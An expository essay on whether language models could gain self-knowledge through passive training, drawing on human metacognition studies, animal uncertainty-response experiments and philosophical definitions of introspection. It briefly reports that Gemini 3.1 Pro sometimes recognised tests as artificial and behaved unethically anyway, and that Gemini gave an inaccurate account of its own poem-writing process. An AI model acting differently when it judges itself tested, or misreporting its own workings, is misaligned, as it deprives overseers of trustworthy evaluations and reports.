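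Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, shows how a network might experiment on itself. His system disables or replaces its own components, observes how its performance changes, and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. When the number of experiments on pairs of components rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate test, the error was 0.0138 when each result stayed with the intervention that caused it, and 0.0740 when Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the interventions.

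This system gets feedback on its own actions, so it isn't a passive learner. But the shuffling shows only that the learner needs accurate records of which change had which effect, not that it must have made the changes itself. A passive system with the same records could presumably learn the same self-model. But a base model's training data contains no such records about the network being trained, because people write the text before that network exists.

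### Taking over other people's words

Most writing about minds is ordinary talk about being sure, forgetting a name or having a hunch, rather than about experiments. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) propose that people learn much of their explicit metacognition from others, partly through such talk. Explicit metacognition is conscious and available in working memory, so a person can use it deliberately and usually report it. They don't think all monitoring is explicit. Skilled typists slow down very slightly after hitting a wrong key, and this automatic response doesn't always match their ability to report the mistake.

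The proposal builds on a suggestion in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) that people have one form of metacognition for controlling their own thinking and another for sharing with others. If the shareable form benefits the group, people have a reason to teach it to each other.

According to Heyes and colleagues, a learner has to discover which feelings are about its own thinking. Someone who meets a bear may be terrified but certain that it is a bear. But people do confuse such feelings. In one experiment, a briefly flashed picture of a disgusted face shifted people's confidence in an unrelated visual judgement. Other people can help by naming a feeling when it occurs, as when a coach tells a nervous athlete that they are excited rather than unprepared.

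A learner also has to work out what these feelings indicate. People tend to judge a statement true if it is easy to process. But after experimenters showed people true statements that were hard to process and false ones that were easy, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Finally, people need shared ways of expressing confidence. Two people may agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure" but disagree about whether "sure" means 75 or 85 percent. Groups that make decisions together quickly settle on a common scale, and those that coordinate better are more accurate.

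Some of the best evidence that people acquire a general skill comes from a training study by Carpenter and colleagues, in which participants who received feedback on their confidence in a perceptual task became better calibrated on a memory task too. Heyes and colleagues also predicted that cultures would differ in how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, although they knew of no research on this. Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman (2023), in *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures*, later found such a difference. They gave shape puzzles to adults from China, Israel and Western countries, and the Western group was the most overconfident and the worst at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This fits the theory, but the groups also differed in how long they worked on the puzzles, and a comparison of countries can't isolate the effect of what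 people had learned from talk about minds.

The theory is only partly encouraging for a system trained on text. A base model encounters far more talk about mental states than any child does, including explicit advice on how to interpret them. But in the theory, the words attach to signals that the learner already has. Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit a core capacity for implicit metacognition. They also consider whether culture might build the mechanisms that evaluate one's own thinking, but say there is no direct evidence on this. So their proposal explains how a learner might come to sort and name its inner signals, but not how it gets those signals.

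A language model may have an internal state of uncertainty that words could describe, since next-token training rewards it for responding to the limits of its own knowledge. The next difficulty is that the model has to encounter those words while it is in that state. A parent asks "Are you sure?" when the child hesitates, so the child hears the word while feeling unsure. In a base model's training data, "I'm not sure" appears when the author was unsure, which coincides with the model's own uncertainty only if the author and the model find the same things difficult.

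People and models often find the same things hard. Most historians know little about an obscure battle, and few texts mention it. A model could therefore use its own uncertainty to estimate that of a text's author, and training might connect the phrase "I'm not sure" to the model's uncertainty. But this connection should weaken wherever people and models find different things hard. People rarely hesitate over the number of letters in a common word, while a model that receives words as whole tokens can find counting them difficult. If a base model learned to hedge only in this way, it should hedge appropriately about obscure battles but sound far too sure about spelling.

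Nearly all the mental concepts in the model's training data are also about other people. Whether this matters depends on how far knowing oneself and understanding others rely on the same mechanisms. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* reports that autistic participants' confidence judgements were less accurate than other people's, and that people's metacognition was worse when a second task occupied their capacity for reading minds. Both results suggest a shared resource. If a model had such a resource, its practice at modelling authors might help it model itself.

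*Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, however, reports four experiments with 374 children in which those who were better at telling which of their own answers were more reliable were no better at telling which of two other people was more accurate. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.06 after controlling for age. One explanation in the paper is that children reason the same way about themselves and others but use different cues, such as a feeling of ease for themselves and facial expressions for others. If so, a model could become very good at judging authors' confidence from their prose without learning which of its own internal states to use in judging itself.

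People can also improve without objective feedback. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes experiments in which people detected faint signals more accurately after discussing what they had perceived. But in a discussion, the other person responds to what you said. A base model is trained on many discussions but doesn't take part in any of them. The social feedback that makes cultural learning work for children becomes available to a model only in post-training.

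### Using confidence in place of results

People can get better at seeing faint patterns without being told when they are right. *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the learner's own confidence takes the place of a reward.

Researchers asked 29 women to judge which way a faint striped patch was tilted when it appeared for a tenth of a second amid visual noise. The women rated their confidence and then gave their answer, and the researchers never told them if it was correct. With practice, the women needed less contrast to get about 80 percent right. They improved only for the orientation they had practised, and the benefit was still detectable ten weeks later.

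In the model that Guggenmos and colleagues fitted to these results, the learner keeps a running average of its confidence, c̄. On each trial it compares its present confidence c with this average:

δ = c − c̄

It then changes the connection between a tilt detector and a decision unit by

Δw = α δ E A

where E is the detector's activity, A is the decision unit's activity and α sets the speed of learning. If the learner is more confident than usual, the connections that produced the judgement get stronger. If it is less confident than usual, they get weaker.

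This only helps if confidence is related to being right. Suppose the learner is right in a proportion p of trials, with average confidence a when right and b when wrong. Once the running average has settled, it is pa + (1 − p)b, so the average signal is

(1 − p)(a − b) after a right answer
−p(a − b) after a wrong answer

If p is 0.8, a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, right answers produce an average signal of +0.04 and wrong ones −0.16. Adding 0.2 to all the confidence ratings doesn't change the signals. So a learner can be badly overconfident overall and still teach itself, as long as it is less confident when it is wrong. The method needs metacognitive sensitivity but not calibration. If a equals b, the signal carries no information about accuracy.

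Brain scans gave some support to the model. The confidence signal δ tracked activity in the ventral striatum and ventral tegmental area, which also respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Women with a stronger response in the left ventral striatum tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.40), but the right side showed only a trend. These correlations can't establish that confidence caused the learning. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* notes that exposure to a stimulus alone may also improve performance. The experimenters also continually adjusted the contrast to hold accuracy near 80 percent, so the difficulty of later patches carried a little information about earlier answers.

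The same mechanism can also mislead a learner. Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, had 64 people learn which of several stimuli paid the most money. In some blocks, people stopped seeing the results partway through, for 5 to 15 choices. Accuracy didn't change during this period, but confidence rose. In the model that best explained people's choices, an option gained value whenever they chose it with more confidence than usual. A learner of this kind can choose an option confidently, value it more as a result, and be more confident next time, without having learned anything about the option.

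These experiments suggest that a self-monitoring signal, once it exists, can replace outside results for a while. They do not show that the signal can develop without feedback. The participants were adults who had spent decades finding out when they were right, and their confidence may have been reliable because of that earlier feedback.

A base model has less need to replace feedback, because training always supplies the true next word. Developers could bring a model closer to the human case by rewarding it for answers it was confident in. The model would then be learning from its own outputs, so its training would no longer be passive, but it still wouldn't get feedback on how those outputs turned out. This method would also carry the risk that Ptasczynski and colleagues found in people.

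The mechanism can work without a concept. In the model of Guggenmos and colleagues, confidence is just the size of the difference between two decision units. The learner uses it to control its own learning. Nelson and Narens might well count this as monitoring and control, but the learner needs no general idea of doubt. Heyes and colleagues think explicit metacognition typically depends on a separate system that weighs further evidence about how reliable a decision is.

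### Reading one's own output

Reading back its own words doesn't change a running model's weights, but it can give the model real information about itself. Suppose that during a conversation a model attempts ten long multiplications and checks them with a calculator. If it got eight wrong, it can reasonably predict that it will get the next one wrong. It could even set itself the test, if passive training has taught it to experiment the way Lampinen's agents did.

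If a model drew a conclusion about itself from a conversation, it would have self-knowledge that didn't depend on action feedback during training. But anyone else who read the conversation could draw the same conclusion, so the model wouldn't have privileged access. It would also lose the knowledge once the conversation was no longer in its context.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, later positions can draw on the internal activity at earlier positions as well as on the words. So when a model returns to a sentence it wrote, it may have access to some of the processing that produced the sentence, which another reader would lack. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use this information to judge their own states.

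To learn about itself from its own words, a model has to treat them as its own, which next-token training discourages. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a model which acts by predicting the next action can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task when the people it learned from knew something that wasn't in the text.

In the history book example from the previous section, the model gives each of four possible years for a battle a probability of 0.25, then picks one at random and writes it down. Suppose the historians in its training data who gave a year were right 97 percent of the time. If the model now reads its own sentence as it would read theirs, its own guess raises its probability for that year from 0.25 to 0.97.

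To avoid this, the model has to treat its output as an intervention. If θ is the true year and a is the act of writing a particular year, the model should use

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

where "do" means that the model produced a itself, without knowing θ. The ordinary conditional probability P(θ | a) is appropriate only if the writer knew something about θ. So to reason correctly about the battle, a model has to distinguish its own words from those of an informed author. This is a modest form of self-knowledge, but it has a clear use, and training on other people's text doesn't reward it.

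*Shaking the foundations* also says that the problem disappears if no hidden factor influences both actions and observations. This probably helps explain why Lampinen's agents imitated their expert so well in the five-variable task. The expert began each episode knowing no more than the agent, and everything it learned was visible in its experiments. Most authors, by contrast, know much more than they write down.

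A model might still recognise its own text. Generated text can drift from the patterns of human writing, and a model that is good at recognising authors might also recognise this style. But recognising that a language model wrote something isn't the same as recognising that "I" wrote it, and text from a similar model could produce the same response.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, gives the run-time loop a much larger role. It treats language models as systems that try to keep their prediction errors low, and their outputs as actions when surrounding software carries them out. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" qualifies if believing it leads me to grab the glass. A goal is something the predictor expects to happen and expects to depend on its actions. Being hydrated can be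 a goal, but the sunrise can't, because it will happen anyway.

On this view, a good predictor that acts should learn to predict its own actions. The essay adds a social reason for self-modelling. If you blunder in chess and your opponent doesn't notice, you may play your next move casually to avoid drawing attention to the mistake. This requires a model of your opponent's model of you. The essay argues that training on human preferences puts similar pressure on language models, because they have to anticipate what users expect of them.

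The definition of an action as a self-fulfilling prediction shows why this argument doesn't extend to base models. During next-token training, a prediction can't make itself true, because the next word is already fixed. Predictions become self-fulfilling only when the model generates text, and by then its weights have stopped changing. So base training doesn't reward the model for learning the difference between predicting a word and choosing it. The essay relies on post-training and the software around the model to turn a predictor into something like an agent, and it acknowledges that the theory still lacks a full mathematical model.

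The essay's main example also has another possible explanation. Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a test as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. How often it did so depended on what kind of test it took the situation to be. The essay suggests that Gemini was producing whatever outcome best fitted the scenario. This may be right, but a model could do that by working out what a story's author wants from a character. It would need to represent the author and the character well, but not its own states.

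### From these materials to a general concept

A passive learner could learn a skill by watching others. Learners in Lampinen's experiments did so, and could apply the skill to problems that were new in specific ways. A passive learner could also get a vocabulary from other people's talk, and a record of its own performance from the run-time loop if it can tell which words are its own. Confidence could serve as a signal for it to monitor, though learners in the human experiments already had such a signal at the start.

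To have a concept of itself, a system would have to connect its internal states with what it says and does. Suppose a base model has an internal state that tracks its uncertainty, perhaps as a by-product of learning to predict. It could learn from its training data to associate that state with phrases like "I'm not sure", because people and models often find the same questions hard. It could also learn from descriptions of careful people that someone who is unsure should look up the answer or try a different method. If the same state then led the model to hedge, look things up and try again on subjects it had never seen, the model would have and use a general concept of its own uncertainty.

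Each step here is plausible for a passive learner, but none of these experiments shows one learner taking all of them. The weakest step is from the author's uncertainty to the model's own. Next-token training rewards the model for using its uncertainty to predict when an author will hedge. It gives no extra reward for hedging when the model is unsure and the author wasn't, and sometimes penalises it. A passive learner could therefore have a reliable signal of its uncertainty, the right words for it and a good idea of how to respond to it, but still apply all three to the author it is imitating instead of itself.

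## How do animal researchers tell self-monitoring from learned avoidance?

If a learner can pick up words for doubt without applying them to itself, its use of those words is weak evidence that it monitors itself. Animal researchers never had verbal reports to rely on, so they had to decide what a dolphin or a monkey must do before anyone should conclude that it can tell when it doesn't know something.

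Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* sets four requirements for demonstrating metacognition. The animal must perform a primary task that researchers can score, such as picking out a picture it saw a minute ago, and it must do better on some trials than on others. It must also have a second response that could reflect monitoring, such as skipping a trial. Finally, researchers must check that this response correlates with accuracy, so that the animal mostly skips trials it would have got wrong.

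An animal can meet all four requirements without monitoring its own mental state. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do. But if a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes because you studied psychology, and your friend could have predicted your success about as well. Hampton calls the memory search a private mechanism, because it uses your privileged access to your own state, and the appeal to your education a public one. Much of the research since the 1990s has tried to find out which kind animals use.

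### The uncertain response

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues published the first study of this kind, on a bottlenosed dolphin. The dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was 2,100 Hz and another if it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. Errors mostly brought a timeout, during which the dolphin could earn nothing.

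*Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) reports that the dolphin used the third paddle most for tones 14 Hz below the high tone. That is about an eighth of a semitone, close to the limit of what he could distinguish. He also slowed down and wavered near that limit, while on easy trials he sometimes swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave soaked the electronics.

Researchers call a response like the third paddle the uncertain response. In a 1997 experiment, rhesus monkeys also used it while judging whether two rectangles of lit pixels had the same density. They declined most often when the difference was barely detectable. Six people did the same task, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with the monkeys'. People who do such tasks say they decline because they feel unsure. The monkeys may decline for the same reason, but the similar pattern doesn't establish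 that.

### How an animal could decline without monitoring itself

The main rival explanation uses only ordinary conditioning:

1. An animal makes many errors on certain stimuli, so it often gets a timeout there instead of food.
2. Those stimuli, and the main responses to them, become unpleasant.
3. The uncertain response never brings a timeout, and in many experiments it brings something good, such as food, a hint or an easy trial.
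4. So the animal learns to make the uncertain response whenever one of those stimuli appears.

On this account, the dolphin learned to press the third paddle for tones just under 2,100 Hz. He didn't need to register how well he could hear them. If his hearing had suddenly improved, he would have kept declining the same tones until he learned otherwise from new rewards.

Hampton describes two further possibilities. First, the animal might use its own behaviour as the cue, for example by learning to press the third paddle whenever it wavers. An onlooker can also see the wavering, so this is still a public mechanism. Second, the responses might compete. If all three paddles are available at once and the dolphin has no strong inclination towards either answer, he is more likely to press the third, even if he has learned nothing about which tones are hard.

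In 2008 Smith and colleagues themselves published a formal model that combines competition with past reward. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, applied it to much of the field, including their own experiment on rats. Let R(x) be the strength of the animal's stronger main response when a stimulus gives it the impression x. This is high for easy stimuli and low near the boundary between the two answers. Past rewards have given the uncertain response a constant strength u, whatever the stimulus. The strongest response wins, so the animal declines when

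R(x) < u

If u is 0.2, for example, the animal answers when R(x) is 0.9 and declines when R(x) is 0.1. To do this, it never has to learn that a particular stimulus is dangerous.

The model also explains a result that researchers had treated as a sign of metacognition. Crystal and Foote's rats heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and judged whether it was short or long. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining the test always earned three. The rats were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, especially when the noise was of medium length. The model can produce this pattern without self-knowledge. Perception varies, so the same noise can seem clear on one trial and borderline on the next. In the model, clear impressions lead to answering and are also more likely to be correct. Crystal and Foote concluded that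 the existing experiments, including theirs, did not require metacognition.

### Declining a memory test before seeing it

Hampton's own experiment, published in 2001, removed several of these alternatives by making monkeys decide whether to take a memory test before seeing it. A rhesus monkey saw a picture, and after a delay it could take the test or decline it on two-thirds of trials. On the other trials it had to take the test. The test was to pick out the picture from a set of four. A correct choice earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining always earned a less attractive food pellet.

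The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they had chosen to take. When Hampton varied the delay between 12.5 and 200 seconds, they declined the test more often after long delays. On some trials he showed no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined.

The monkeys couldn't have been avoiding particular pictures, because the set changed daily and they chose whether to take the test before it appeared. Choosing before they saw the answers also meant that they couldn't have noticed themselves wavering between them, and that an urge to touch an answer couldn't have competed with the urge to decline. A long delay is a public cue, since an observer who timed it could predict that the monkey would have forgotten. The trials with no picture are more informative because, although an observer could also notice that the picture was missing, the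 monkeys had had no chance to learn that a missing picture leads to failure.

Hampton tentatively considered introspection the most likely explanation after eliminating others. Another possible explanation is that a monkey can tell when it is generally alert, for instance from its posture, and takes the test only then. But this would explain the trials with no picture only if the picture itself triggers the alert state.

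Crystal and Foote thought their model could explain these results. A memory fades with time, and on a trial with no picture the monkey has only a faint trace from the trial before. If that trace is weaker than the constant pull of the decline option, the monkey declines. This explanation still makes the monkey's choice depend on the strength of its own memory, which is very different from avoiding a tone. Researchers still disagree about whether responding to a weak memory requires a second-order state or only the memory itself.

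### Betting on an answer already given

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, asked for the judgement after the answer instead. In their memory task, a monkey saw six pictures one at a time, then nine together, including one of the original six. The monkey touched the one that seemed familiar, then placed a bet before finding out if it was right. A high bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong. A low bet always won one token. The monkey could later exchange tokens for food.

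If the probability of being right is p, a high bet earns on average

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

tokens. This exceeds one token only when p is more than two-thirds. A monkey that wants tokens should therefore bet high when it is fairly sure and low otherwise. The monkeys did bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. (Later studies measure this metacognitive sensitivity more carefully.)

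The monkeys had first learned to bet in perceptual tasks, and the skill carried over to this memory task, where a rule such as "bet low when two lines look alike" would have been useless. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. A general concept of one's own ignorance should support more than one kind of response, so it matters that monkeys could learn both to bet and to ask for hints. But since they had to learn to ask for hints, the experiment doesn't show that one internal state produced both abilities.

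An animal that bets after answering can also use a public cue, such as how long it took to answer. Hampton points out that the monkeys took longer over wrong answers and bet low after slow ones. They could have learned to bet low whenever they had been slow. Transfer between tasks doesn't rule this out, because slow answers tend to be wrong in memory tasks too.

Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, checked whether slow responding could be the cue for declining in a harder task. Six monkeys saw five pictures in sequence, drawn from a pool of 6,000, and then had to choose which of two had come first or decline the test. They declined more often when the two pictures had been close together in the sequence, which made the test harder. They were also slower to decline than to accept (about 1.57 seconds against 1.37). But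 their speed did not vary with how far apart the pictures had been, so slowness can't explain why they declined more of the harder tests.

### Withholding the results

In most of these experiments the animal learned the result after every trial. Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, deferred feedback until the end of each block of four trials. Two monkeys judged whether a box of pixels was sparse or dense, or chose a question mark to decline. At the end of the block, the computer delivered all the food they had earned, followed by all the timeouts, each lasting 20 seconds with a buzzer. A monkey that got three rewards and one timeout could not tell which of its answers had been wrong.

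Human participants and one of the two monkeys declined adaptively under these conditions. That monkey kept doing so when the experimenters moved him to new density ranges, where feedback on difficult boxes was always deferred.

The monkey's errors are the best evidence of what he was doing. The boxes had 26 levels of density, and "sparse" was correct up to level 13, but he switched from "sparse" to "dense" at about level 9. As a result, he was right 95 percent of the time at level 6 and only 24 percent of the time at level 13. He declined equally often at both levels, whereas an animal that avoids stimuli with a poor record of reward should decline far more often at level 13. He chose the question mark, which let him decline, most often around level 9, where he found the choice hardest, and less often on either side.

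This matters because deferring feedback doesn't completely hide the reward record. Imagine a simple learner that gives each of its four answers an equal share of the credit for the block. If it is right with probability p on a certain stimulus and with average probability q on the other three trials, the average credit for that stimulus is

(p + 3q) / 4

With q at 0.8, stimuli like those at levels 6 and 13 get 0.84 and 0.66, respectively. This difference is a quarter of what immediate feedback would give, but a learner could still detect it over thousands of trials, so the delay alone doesn't exclude learned avoidance. The stronger evidence against it is that the monkey's declining did not follow the record.

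The same result shows a limit of monitoring without feedback. The monkey could tell when a decision was close, but not that he had put the boundary in the wrong place. At level 13 he was usually wrong, yet he answered as readily as he did at level 6. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, consider this a fault in the method because it weakens the relation between how often the animal is right and how uncertain it appears. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to show accurate self-knowledge, but a system that monitors its own decisions and never sees the results should make this kind of mistake.

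One monkey's success is weak evidence for a general claim. Justin Couchman and colleagues extended the method in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010). They trained monkeys to tell sparse boxes from dense ones, then moved them to different judgements, such as whether a line was short or long, or an ellipse round or flat. Brightness did not help in some of these tasks. The monkeys again received feedback only after each block of trials, and they still declined the hardest trials. A learned aversion to boxes of medium density could not explain which ellipses they avoided.

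### What the critics think is left

Deferred feedback counts against learned avoidance of particular stimuli, but it doesn't rule out the response-strength model. In that model, both main responses are weak near the point where the animal itself switches between them. The pull of the question mark is constant, so it is stronger than either response there, whatever rewards the animal has received for those stimuli. This predicts roughly what the monkey did. Crystal and Foote add that the pull could have come from earlier training, in which the monkeys earned food for moving the joystick downwards, the same movement that now selected the question mark.

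Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that researchers could never remove reward entirely, and don't need to. Suppose a quiz host offers you $1,000 for naming the winner of a football match, and you have no idea which of the two teams won. Guessing wins you $500 on average and saying "don't know" wins you nothing, so it makes sense to guess, however aware you are of your ignorance. Animals also need some form of reward for declining. In their view, the important question is what information the animal uses to choose.

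Smith's group had already tried to make the uncertain response, which let monkeys decline a trial, as unrewarding as possible. In another 2006 experiment, monkeys judged whether a display had more or fewer dots than a central number, which changed between sessions. Declining only moved them on to the next trial, chosen at random, yet they declined most often when the number of dots was near the centre. Crystal and Foote replied that declining still saves the time lost after an error. In their simulation of this experiment, an intermediate tendency to decline produced the most food per minute.

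Smith and colleagues have a good argument against the idea that saving time fully explains why monkeys decline trials. A monkey that declined every trial would never eat, and one that declined easy trials would only delay its food. Reward can explain why a monkey declines at all, but declining speeds up reward only on hard trials, so the monkey must have some way to pick them out. Jozefowiez and colleagues could accept this, since they also think the dispute is about information.

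Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning explains the monkeys' behaviour, including the results of Couchman and colleagues. Such an account could draw on the immediate feedback that the successful monkey in the 2006 experiment briefly received on the easiest boxes in each new range. An animal could learn strong responses to these extremes that weaken towards the middle of the range, even without feedback there.

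Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) replied in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* by asking what a successful model can prove. They fitted two models, each with two adjustable numbers, to about 3,000 trials from a macaque called Murph. In the associative model, reward history set the strength of each response. In the metacognitive model, the animal placed two confidence limits on the scale of density and declined any trial that fell between them. The associative model's predictions differed from Murph's response rates by an average of 0.019, and the metacognitive model's by 0.014. When they fitted each model to the other's output, the match was almost perfect, which showed that both models described the same curve.

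This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects metacognition because an associative model fits, but it doesn't support metacognition either, as Smith, Zakrzewski and Church accept. To choose between the two explanations, researchers need experiments in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church also argue that metacognition is the simpler hypothesis, because one uncertainty signal would work in every task, while associative theorists have variously appealed to aversion, reward history, slow responses and wavering. This argument has some force, although a single publicly observable cue, such as slowness, could also work in many tasks.

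Comparing species seemed like a way to separate self-monitoring from learned avoidance. Pigeons are good at learning associations, but they have not reliably declined difficult tests, even when doing so earned them food. Six capuchin monkeys easily learned a "middle" response to boxes of medium density, but they hardly used an uncertain response when it was offered instead for the same boxes. Five of the six still ignored it after the experimenters raised the timeout to 90 seconds. Smith and colleagues argue that these animals should have done well if conditioning were enough.

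Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, give a different reason for the capuchins' failure. With two possible answers, a guess succeeds half the time, and capuchins may not mind that risk. When a later experiment gave them six options, reducing a guess's chance of success to less than 20 percent, they began to decline adaptively. So the earlier failure may be better evidence of capuchins' attitude to risk than of whether they monitor themselves.

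In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Peter Carruthers agrees with Smith's group that conditioning cannot account for the primate results. He proposes that a monkey facing a difficult box imagines choosing "dense", expects the choice to fail and feels bad about it, so the question mark seems better by comparison. In a memory test, the monkey might follow the rule "take the test only if that picture was on the screen", applying it to whatever image comes to mind. On this account, the monkey thinks about pictures and outcomes but never represents its own mind, so it doesn't meet Carruthers's requirement for metacognition in the full sense.

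He also proposed testing whether people who have difficulty representing their own minds still decline normally, as they should if declining doesn't depend on that ability. Carruthers and Williams report such a study from 2019, in which autistic and non-autistic adults did a task modelled on the monkeys' and rated their confidence. The autistic group did worse on the confidence ratings but just as well on the monkeys' task. The correlation between the two tasks was close to zero in both groups.

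This is good evidence that declining a hard trial and reporting confidence use different resources. It doesn't show that declining involves no monitoring, and Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there might be two separate kinds of metacognition. Defenders of the metacognitive interpretation also ask how the monkey knows that its choice is likely to fail. The box of pixels doesn't contain that information, so something in the monkey has to register that its own judgement is too close to call. This is arguably monitoring, even if the monkey has no concept of judgement.

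Brain studies offer some support for a separate monitoring process. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes experiments in which impairing part of the prefrontal cortex separated monkeys' memory or perception from their judgements about it, so that they could know an answer and behave as if they didn't. If monkeys declined simply because a memory was weak, the two should be harder to separate. But a distinct process for estimating risk might also be separable from memory, so these results don't rule out Carruthers's explanation.

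### The feedback the animals had already had

Taking away feedback strengthens the case for metacognition, because the simplest rival explanation depends on feedback. But Smith's group removed only the link between particular results and particular answers, in one task, after the monkeys had already learned how to use the question mark. The deferred-feedback monkeys are therefore not examples of self-monitoring in a system that never learns from the results of its actions.

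Those monkeys began with blocks of a single trial, so their feedback was in effect immediate at first. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys had earlier training in betting. Templer and colleagues used monkeys with about two years of computer testing, and first checked that they remembered how to decline trials. Before starting the new task, each monkey had to decline the hardest trials of a familiar task at a rate at least 30 percentage points higher than the easiest ones.

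*Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* comes closer to removing this history. In that experiment, 120 monkeys each had one turn to search for food that a person appeared to hide in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to search in the right place. Those whose view had been blocked tended to peer into a central spot where they could check both hiding places. With only one turn, no monkey could have learned this from rewards during the experiment, but all of them had spent their lives looking for food and sometimes failing to find it.

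Smith and colleagues regard experience of errors and punishments as a proper part of metacognition, because animals learn from it to recognise doubt and danger. They regret that their own method has to exclude it. The animal studies therefore suggest that monitoring can continue, and extend to new tasks, when an animal rarely sees the results of its actions. The studies can't show that monitoring could develop in an animal that had never seen any results, because nobody could raise a monkey that way.

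A base model is closer to that case. If it hedged appropriately, researchers could not explain this as learned avoidance, the usual rival explanation in animal research, because no answer has ever brought it a penalty. They would instead have to rule out imitation, since a model, unlike a monkey, has read millions of other people's expressions of doubt.

### What a convincing test requires

Researchers have come to agree on more than the earlier disputes might suggest. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, while the evidence on capuchins remains unclear. Hampton (2019) concluded that some monkeys' metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private states, which he had considered only tentatively ten years before. Beran (2019), one of Smith's regular collaborators, still saw important empirical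 and theoretical challenges. There is more agreement about the controls a test needs:

1. The response should transfer to new stimuli, and preferably to a new kind of task, without retraining. Otherwise the animal may have learned a separate rule for each stimulus. Crystal and Foote's rats chose before the test, but never had to apply the skill to new stimuli.
2. No public cue should be enough to identify the hard trials. The cue might be the length of a delay or the animal's own slowness. People use outside cues to judge their own knowledge too, as Subias and colleagues point out, so an animal that relies on one may still be metacognitive. The test just can't show it.
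3. The stimulus should have no history of reward or penalty that could make the animal avoid it. Researchers can use new stimuli, let every picture serve equally often as a right and a wrong answer, or defer the results.
4. The animal should make its judgement before the stimulus reappears for the test. It then has to rely on what it remembers, and cannot react to the difficulty of the choice in front of it. Bets placed after an answer fail this requirement, although they do prevent the answer and the judgement from competing.

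No experiment rules out every alternative explanation, so Subias and colleagues recommend testing the same species in several ways. An animal might pass one test by noticing that it is slow to respond and another by avoiding unpleasant stimuli. If it also passes a test where neither cue is available, its success is harder to explain without self-monitoring.

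## What do philosophers require of genuine self-knowledge?

Animal researchers nearly agree on which controls to use, but not on what ability an animal has if it passes them. Carruthers, for example, accepts the primate results but requires more for self-knowledge than Smith's group does. The disagreement is wider for language models, which produce fluent statements about themselves. Philosophers differ over what must underlie such a statement for it to count as self-knowledge.

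The differences show up, for example, when a language model writes a sentence and then correctly says whether the software sampled it at a high or low temperature.

### What temperature is

Temperature is a setting in the software that picks each token. The network gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

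Here T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A lower T shifts probability towards the most likely words, and a higher T spreads it out, which is why high temperatures produce stranger text. In the earlier "So long and thanks for" example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08. At T = 0.5, "all" rises to 0.58 and "that" falls to 0.02. At T = 1.5, "all" falls to 0.38 and "that" rises to 0.12.

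The network has already computed its scores for a token when the temperature comes into play. The setting can affect the network only through the token that the software then picks, which becomes part of the next input. So if h is the network's internal state and x₁, …, xₜ is the text so far,

I(T; h | x₁, …, xₜ) = 0

Once we know the text, the network's internal state adds no information about the temperature. Unless somebody tells the model the temperature, it can only infer it from the text or guess.

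### An accurate report with the right cause

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count the temperature report as introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require the mind to be directly present to itself. It fits theories that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the understanding they have of others, though Comșa and Shanahan take no position on whether those theories are right about people.

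The definition does exclude some self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not do. A few of the steps might loosely correspond to something real, since a rhyme scheme, once begun, influences the lines that follow. But Gemini was most likely imitating how people describe writing poems.

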